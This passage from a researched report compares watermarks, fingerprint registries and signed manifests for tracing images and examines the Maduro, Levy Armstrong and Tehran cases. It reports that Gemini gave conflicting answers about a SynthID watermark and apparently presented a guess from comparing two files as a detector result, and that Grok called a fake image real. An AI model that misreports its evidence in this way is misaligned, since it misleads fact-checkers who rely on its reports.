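The rows are not directly comparable. The audio and video fingerprints had looser thresholds, and the video watermark only had to match a number the testers already knew, which is easier than finding the right entry in a registry. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 different numbers, so a larger registry would have to reuse them.

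If the two image methods failed independently, about 85% of copies would pass at least one, but only 69% do because the same changes defeat both. Large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, and screenshot layouts stopped both the TrustMark watermark and the DINOv2 fingerprint. The fingerprint did better with added borders and slight rotation, and the watermark with noise and overlaid text. Jia and colleagues warn that two apparently independent signals may fail together after an AI model regenerates a picture, a case the benchmark did not test.

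The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding the TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC code so much that 62% of marked images no longer matched their unmarked originals. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise services to avoid this problem by computing the fingerprint from the marked file they publish.

### Why a bigger registry makes more mistakes

As with watermarks that carry user numbers, the risk of a coincidence grows with the number of comparisons, and a fingerprint search compares the file with every entry. If a registry has *N* entries and an unregistered picture has an average chance *p* of wrongly matching each one, the expected number of false matches per unregistered picture is

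*N* × *p*.

For the benchmark's registry, this is 98,985 × 10⁻⁷, or about one false match per 100 unregistered pictures. The measured rate was similar. The smaller DINOv2 model matched 180 of 26,820 altered copies of unregistered images (0.7%) to somebody else's entry. As in the earlier AI-detector example, even a rate this low could produce more false matches than correct ones if few of the pictures people check are registered.

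With ten million entries, the same threshold would produce about one false match for every unregistered picture. To get back to one false match per 100 unregistered pictures, the service would need a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison. The benchmark could only test rates down to one in 100 million, where the smaller DINOv2 model's detection rate had already fallen from 61.2% to 57.1%. These results therefore don't show how well a registry the size of a large photo agency's archive would work.

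Near-copies make recovery even harder. The Amazon collection contains many images of products that differ only in colour or mounting, and the researchers removed thousands of them before their main test. When they left them in and counted them as separate files, no method found more than 24% of the altered copies, because the thresholds had to be strict enough to tell the near-copies apart. A second check comparing fine details of the file with the stored original did not solve the problem, since near-copies share those details too. News archives may have the same difficulty with photographs taken in bursts.

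An attacker can also force a false match. By changing pixels by at most 4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, the researchers made 87% of unrelated test images match a chosen entry under the contest-winning fingerprint. PDQ and ISCC were much harder to fool this way. The hard binding check would reject a forged match, but it would also reject every legitimate copy that a platform had recompressed. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend treating a match as a pointer to a candidate manifest that someone still has to confirm.

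Anyone who reads a manifest can read the fingerprint in it, and that fingerprint can reveal something about the picture. Researchers trained a model that turned some fingerprints back into recognisable thumbnails. *Soft Redaction* proposes storing a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would let a checker confirm that two fingerprints are close without seeing the stored one.

### When the signals disagree

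A file's watermark and manifest can contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed how easily this can happen in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark to mark them as AI-generated. They then signed each picture twice, once with a manifest stating that AI had created it and once with a manifest recording only that a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" had edited it. The second manifest omitted the field for AI origin, as C2PA's rules allow.

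Both manifests had valid signatures. The Content Credentials Verify website labelled the first version as AI-generated but the second as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. The website reads manifests but doesn't check for watermarks.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both signals together and sorting files as follows:

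| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid manifest** | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI; otherwise an "authenticated fake" | The manifest is the only evidence |
| **No valid manifest** | Evidence of AI, but no history | No evidence either way |

This check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including versions that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survived those changes, since the sorting is a simple rule. The test set included no genuine photographs, so the study doesn't show how often a false watermark reading would make an honest photographer look like a forger. The researchers also wrote the misleading manifests themselves, so it is unclear which commercial editing programs would produce one.

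"Authenticated fake" is also too strong a label for some of these files. If someone generates a picture with AI and then adjusts its colours in an ordinary editor, the manifest correctly identifies the editor and the watermark correctly identifies the generator. The two contradict each other only if the manifest lists a camera as the picture's source, or if a website presents "edited" as meaning that a person made the picture.

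Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA require editing programs to check files for existing watermarks before signing them. This would catch the omission at its source, but an editing program would need access to every major company's detector, and companies restrict access to theirs for good reason. A false alarm would also enter the signed record, where it would look more authoritative than in a detector's report. Recording that a particular detector had found a particular mark would be safer than stating that the picture was AI-generated.

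If an attacker removes the watermark before signing, the joint check finds no conflict. The misleading manifest is then the only evidence left.

The opposite problem arises in the attack described earlier, in which someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph. The manifest and watermark both indicate that AI was involved, so Nemecek and colleagues' scheme would class the file as "Verified Synthetic", although nearly all of it came from a camera. A joint check can't catch this because neither signal is false.

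Soft bindings offer a partial remedy. A tool that only detects the watermark can report little more than "AI", but one that uses the watermark to retrieve the stored manifest can find the changed region and earlier thumbnail that Young and colleagues recommend showing. They also want platforms to let users download the complete manifest, and they suggest that photographers could one day store their own signed manifests in a shared system. A checker could then recover the camera's earlier, dated record as well as the AI editor's later one.

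Jia and colleagues recommend showing such disagreements instead of merging the signals into a single score. Averaging "edited in an ordinary program" and "made with AI" would hide that both may be true.

### Fingerprint look-up and searching by hand

Fingerprint look-up and source matching both look for an earlier file that resembles the suspect one, and reverse image search engines use fingerprints themselves. The two methods differ in the index they search and in who or what judges the match. A search engine covers pages that its crawler has found on the public web, so it can find an old news photograph that nobody ever signed. A registry covers only files that somebody chose to register, but it can identify a picture that its owner has never published, and it returns a signed record instead of a web page whose date may be wrong.

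In a hand search, a person judges whether two pictures share a source, whereas an automatic look-up accepts only matches that score above a fixed threshold, so it can reject the right one. In the benchmark, the best permissively licensed fingerprint ranked the true original first for 87% of altered copies, but only 65% scored high enough for the software to accept them. An investigator who could see the top result would have seen the right picture in many of the remaining cases.

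The gap is widest for the heavily edited files that fact-checkers care about. In a separate test on 6,000 partly edited images, SSCD, another copy-detection model, ranked the original first 98% of the time, but when the edit covered a quarter of the picture, only 33% of the copies passed the threshold. This supports Young and colleagues' view of fingerprints as an aid to human investigators. But a search for an unregistered picture also returns a top result, which is always wrong, so the investigator has to be willing to reject it.

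Software can then help with the comparison. When the researchers aligned the edited copies with their originals, a simple map of pixel differences located the changes fairly well. It did best on replaced text and worst on areas that an AI tool had filled in to match their surroundings. Few pixels change in those areas, and a person comparing by eye would probably struggle with them too.

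## Three files on which more than one method was tried

Researchers who benchmark watermarks and fingerprints know the right answer in advance because they make the altered copies themselves. Journalists checking a viral file don't, and the closest they come to a test is a case where several of them tried different methods on the same file. Three such cases from 2025 and 2026 are well documented: an AI image of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro under arrest, an altered photograph of an American activist that the White House posted, and a video of air strikes on Tehran.

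### The arrest of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Maduro in Caracas, and President Donald Trump announced the operation on his platform Truth Social. A picture soon spread of men in military fatigues holding Maduro beside an aircraft. One of the men had the initials of the US Drug Enforcement Administration on his chest. Many posts called the picture the first photograph of Maduro in custody. Trump later posted a genuine photograph, in which Maduro wore a grey tracksuit and eye shields.

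Fact-checkers traced the picture's source and tested it for a watermark on the same day. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, found that it seemed to come from the X account of Ian Weber, who describes himself as an "AI video art enthusiast". Hagin also shared an analysis by Gemini, Google's chatbot, which attributed the picture to Google's AI. PolitiFact cites two posts by Hagin, both dated 3 January. Members of the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking network got a positive result for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, hours before an official photograph appeared, according to EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026).

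Weber said publicly on 5 January that he had made the picture with AI, and gave the news agency AFP the details the next day. The Star's *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* reports the interview. He had used Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, with a prompt that translates from Spanish as "Nicolas Maduro detained by American assault forces. Put granular photo." He cropped out the visible Gemini watermark and posted the result within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement. His account had fewer than 78 followers, and he said he wanted to see whether an account that small could make a picture go viral.

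Like the claims to the Rafah picture, this admission needs checking. The prompt screenshot is weak evidence, and Weber's mention of a Google tool adds little because fact-checkers had already published the SynthID result. The timing is much better evidence. The picture was probably made after news of the capture broke, and Weber posted it at most 20 minutes after the announcement. An impostor would have had to find somebody else's picture and repost it in that time, and no earlier copy has turned up. However, AFP interviewed him through direct messages on X and describes him as someone who "goes by" Ian Weber. The evidence identifies the person behind the account, but his legal name may be different.

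Weber's crop removed the visible watermark but left the hidden one readable. If his account is right, every copy online descends from the cropped file, and fact-checkers detected SynthID in several of them. Full Fact put several near-identical later versions through Google's reverse image search, which flagged some as made with Google AI and not others. Full Fact suggested that people might have cropped the unflagged copies, added a filter, taken a screenshot or photographed a screen. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so the case doesn't show how much cropping alone damaged the hidden watermark. PolitiFact looked for uncropped copies before it asked Gemini, presumably meaning copies that nobody had cropped further.

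The version that circulated most widely at first was especially hard to check. It looked like a photograph of a screen, with a news ticker and other television graphics around the picture. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reports that a clearer copy tested positive, but only in small areas of the picture. It attributes this to later changes, including a date stamp and a grainy effect. Some of the grain may have been there from the start, since Weber asked for it in the prompt.

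A watermark that survives only in patches could mislead an investigator, because a real photograph retouched with AI gives a similar result. SynthID can't distinguish the two, but in this case other evidence did. Weber's prompt described the whole scene, and genuine footage of Maduro's arrival showed him in different clothes with different escorts.

SynthID also couldn't distinguish Weber's picture from other people's. The EBU's fact-checkers tested an Instagram slideshow of similar but sharper pictures, posted by someone who claimed to be a professional in artificial intelligence. Every picture tested positive, with very high confidence over large areas. The watermark linked all the files to Google, though they apparently had different makers, and only the posting accounts distinguished them.

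None of these fact-checks mentions a content credential. Google was already attaching credentials to pictures made in the Gemini app, so the file Weber downloaded probably had one. The credential is unlikely to have survived both his crop and the upload to X. Weber told AFP he had left his post online so that fact-checkers would not lose the picture's "traceability", but the uncropped download would be far more useful to them. If that file still had a valid manifest, it would confirm which tool made the picture without relying on his word, and having the file would support his claim to be the creator.

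The correct answer spread less widely than the picture. Some users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the image was real, and it sometimes replied that it was. Weber's own correction, posted as a reply under the original, got almost no attention.

### The White House's photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

Nekima Levy Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested her over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, where an immigration official is also a pastor. San Mateo Daily Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact-check, gives the times of the posts that followed, all on X and in US Eastern Time:

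- **9:28 a.m.** Attorney General Pam Bondi announces the arrest.
- **10:21 a.m.** Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posts a photograph of Levy Armstrong in custody with a neutral expression.
- **10:54 a.m.** The White House posts what looks like the same photograph, except that she is sobbing.

By that afternoon, people had seen the White House version about 2.5 million times.

Source matching was easy, because the two versions appeared 33 minutes apart on prominent accounts. The badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain to the left of her head are in the same positions in both, so these are not two photographs taken moments apart. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, overlaid them and concluded that the White House had shared a manipulated image. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With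 AI* (2026) reports that image search tools found Noem's version first on her account and the tearful version first on the White House's.

The order of the posts alone doesn't prove which version is the original, because an official could have removed tears from a genuine picture and posted the result first. Other evidence rules this out. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest and that she never appears to cry in the video, which runs for more than seven minutes. Her lawyer, who was there, described her as calm. Both men are on her side, but the White House did not defend the picture with tears as genuine and called it a meme.

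The video also shows an agent holding up a phone, apparently recording, while assuring Levy Armstrong that the footage would not be on Twitter. No published evidence shows that this agent took Noem's photograph.

#### Three answers about one watermark

To find out whether Google's AI had made the edit, The Intercept, a US news site, gave Gemini three files: the picture saved from the White House's account, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports the results.

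Gemini reported that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two files, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story on that basis. A few hours later a Google spokesperson said that the company could not reproduce the result, and asked whether The Intercept could. When its journalists tried again, Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture an authentic photograph. Less than an hour later, Gemini cited SynthID and reported that Google's AI had not made the image.

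Google repeatedly asked for the exact prompt that had produced the positive result. The Intercept had not kept it, but supplied the files and suggested that Google check its own logs. Google never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept amended its article and headline two days after publication.

The fault could lie in the watermark, the detector or the chatbot. A damaged watermark can't by itself explain why the answer changed, because the White House file was the same each time. A faulty detector can't fully explain it either. If it gives the same picture the same score, it will repeat its error on every attempt, whether it missed a real mark or found one that isn't there. A score very close to the threshold might cross it if Gemini resized the picture differently or Google updated the software between tests, but nothing published suggests that either happened.

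The chatbot is the most likely source of the inconsistency, and it is clearly at fault for calling the picture authentic. In that answer, Gemini described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's photograph but not the one in question. In the positive answer, Gemini wrote that technical markers in the files indicated the use of AI "to alter the subject's appearance", but SynthID doesn't report what an edit did to a person's face. Gemini had both the altered and unaltered versions by then, so it could have guessed which was fake by comparing them and then presented the guess as a SynthID result.

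In July 2026 Google fixed a fault in which Gemini seemed to repeat its answer about one file for later files in the same chat. That fault doesn't fit this case well, because Noem's photograph was in the same batch and got a different answer from the other two.

That leaves open which SynthID answer was right. The negative one has more support, since Google's staff could not get a positive result either, though the company had an interest in that outcome. An investigator could avoid relying on the chatbot by running the White House file through SynthID Detector, which is now open to the public, with Noem's version as a control. A positive result for the altered file alone would be good evidence that a Google tool was used. If the result were negative, the picture could still have come from another company's tool, or X's recompression could have damaged the watermark.

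#### What the AI detectors made of it

The *New York Times* tried AI detectors instead. The Star's reprint, *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Most of the detectors classified the altered White House image as real, and most also missed AI edits to real photographs in the newspaper's own tests.

This may be because most of the picture still came from a camera, although somebody had changed Levy Armstrong's face and, according to the digital rights group EFF, darkened her skin. A detector that gives one verdict for a whole file can miss changes to a small but important part of it. An exception was Resemble.AI, which judged Noem's photograph real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. EFF quotes that result from the *Times*. The *Times* also got both Gemini and Grok to produce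 pictures nearly identical to the White House's version, so the look of the edit doesn't identify the tool.

Comparing the two posts was quicker and more reliable than any of this software, but it was possible only because Noem had published the photograph. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that the altered image had no visible sign of editing and that the change was apparent only beside the other version. If Noem had posted nothing, the evidence against the picture would have been the husband's video and the lawyer's word.

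#### Who made the edit

Nobody has publicly identified the person who altered the photograph. NOTUS says the White House communications team posted it. When asked about the picture, officials pointed to a post by Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director, that said "The memes will continue." IBTimes UK noted in *White House Confirms Altered Arrest Image 'For Giggles'* (2026) that this response did not say who had created the image or how. Farid told CBS News that the method was unclear but that AI was likely, while the *Washington Post* left open the possibility of ordinary editing software.

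A staff member may have made the edit, or a supporter may have sent it in. Reverse image search can't settle this if somebody shared the file privately. Some arguments don't depend on who made the edit. Levy Armstrong's lawyer later cited the picture in a court filing as evidence of the government's bad faith, according to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. That argument depends only on who first published the picture, which nobody disputes.

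### The video of the strikes on Tehran

On 15 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, two explosions hit a busy junction in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. A 12-second video, apparently from a traffic camera, shows one blast hitting a building and another, about a second later, throwing cars waiting at a junction into the air. Iranian state television called it footage of a war crime.

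WITNESS staff give 15 June as the date state media circulated the clip, both in the Reuters Institute article on open-source investigation and in a longer account, *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025). But that is the date of the strikes. The video came out on Thursday 3 July, according to reports from the time, including Sinaiee's *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (2025) and The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025). The 18-day gap affects how strong some of the evidence is.

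The dispute is about whether this video is an unaltered recording of the strikes. No one disputes that they happened or that they killed civilians. One investigator worked out the precise coordinates of both impacts. BBC Persian (2025) compared the video with pictures taken just after the attack and others from the rebuilding a few days later, and confirmed it as authentic. The Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh also judged it genuine.

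Specialists who work with WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which examines suspected fakes, were less sure. Some of their AI detection tools found evidence of generative AI. The specialists pointed to blurring in parts of the frame that could indicate in-painting, the use of AI to fill in or replace one area of a picture. They also thought the explosion affected the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Farid and the BBC's verification team found no conclusive signs of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory call the case unresolved.

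#### Why the right location was not enough

Geolocation tests only the fixed parts of a scene. In the Tehran video, the suspicions were about the blast, the vehicles and the people, which an editor could have altered without affecting the match.

Some invented numbers show what a match does achieve. Suppose that before checking the location, an investigator thinks a video is 70% likely to be genuine, 15% likely to be real footage with an AI edit, and 15% likely to be either wholly generated or filmed somewhere else. The location will match in both of the first two cases, but suppose it matches only 2% of the time in the last. After a match, the probabilities are

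- genuine: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.02) ≈ 82%
- real footage with an AI edit: 0.15 / 0.853 ≈ 18%
- generated or filmed elsewhere: 0.003 / 0.853 ≈ 0.4%.

The match almost rules out an invented or misplaced scene. But the genuine video is still 4.7 times as likely as the edited one, just as it was before the check. The probability of an edit has risen slightly, because one of the alternatives is now very unlikely.

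On 23 June, during the same war, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and within minutes an X account posted a clip of the prison gate blowing apart. Israel's foreign minister shared it. The attack and the gate were real, but the clip was probably AI-generated from an old photograph. DW noticed that the bushes in it were bare, whereas pictures of the damage showed them in full summer leaf. Alimardani and Gregory report that the clip contained still images of the gate from a 2021 article. Finding the earlier picture exposed the clip, which would have passed a location check because its maker had started from a picture of the right place.

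BBC Persian's comparison of the Tajrish video with the aftermath was a stronger test than the coordinates because it concerned the damage itself. A crater in the right part of the road is hard to explain if someone invented the second blast. But anyone faking the clip would have had 18 days to study published pictures of the damage. The same match would have been much more convincing in a video released within the hour.

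The signs of manipulation are ambiguous too. The clip is a recording of a screen showing security-camera footage, and refilming and compression can both produce blur. Alimardani and Gregory, who both work for WITNESS, acknowledge that most detection tools perform badly on low-quality social media files. A journalist, Mehdi Arafati, later published a better copy. The case for in-painting would be stronger if the blurred patches also appeared in that copy, but WITNESS's accounts don't mention anyone comparing the two.

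The best evidence would be the file from the camera's own recorder, or footage of the same seconds from another camera, but neither seems to have become public. Without them, the investigators established where the scene was and, less firmly, that the damage fits. They did not establish who released the clip first. State television broadcast it on the same day it appeared on social media. The clip is a recording of a screen, so there was no content credential to check. No account mentions a watermark test.

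### Looking for a case that a content credential settled

No well-documented case seems to exist in which a content credential resolved a public dispute about where a file came from. The nearest is another fake from the Maduro raid, a video that appeared to show Trump watching the operation live from a "war room". The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) traced it to a campaign planning session in May 2024, with AI-generated tactical feeds of Caracas laid over maps of US swing states. In a single sentence, Misbar also reports that C2PA metadata showed the file was re-rendered on 3 January 2026 with "a standard video-to-video diffusion model".

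No other outlet appears to have confirmed this, and the description is unusual for a manifest, which would normally identify a signer and a particular product. Misbar mentions neither, so it may have been reading ordinary metadata, which is much weaker evidence. A valid manifest would have identified the tool and the date of the edit. The 2024 session is a separate finding, and the manifest would have led to it only if the software had listed the earlier video as an ingredient.

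Cases are scarce partly because, when a credential gives a platform or journalist the answer at once, no dispute follows and nobody writes it up. The files that do cause disputes tend to have lost their records or never had any. In January 2026 Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told the Associated Press that he didn't expect C2PA's system to be widely adopted for at least another year (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*).

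The table gives the best available answer for each file, with the evidence in brackets. None of these answers came from a content credential.

| File | Original | Tool | First publisher | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro image | None (creator's account) | Google AI (SynthID); Nano Banana Pro (creator's account) | Ian Weber's X account (search for earlier copies) | The person behind that account (admission and timing) |
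| Levy Armstrong photograph | The photograph Noem posted (source matching) | Unknown; Gemini's answers about SynthID conflict | The White House's X account (reverse image search) | Unknown |
| Tehran video | Unconfirmed; no camera file is public | Unknown; specialists disagree on whether anyone used AI | Unclear; state television and social media on the same day | Unknown |
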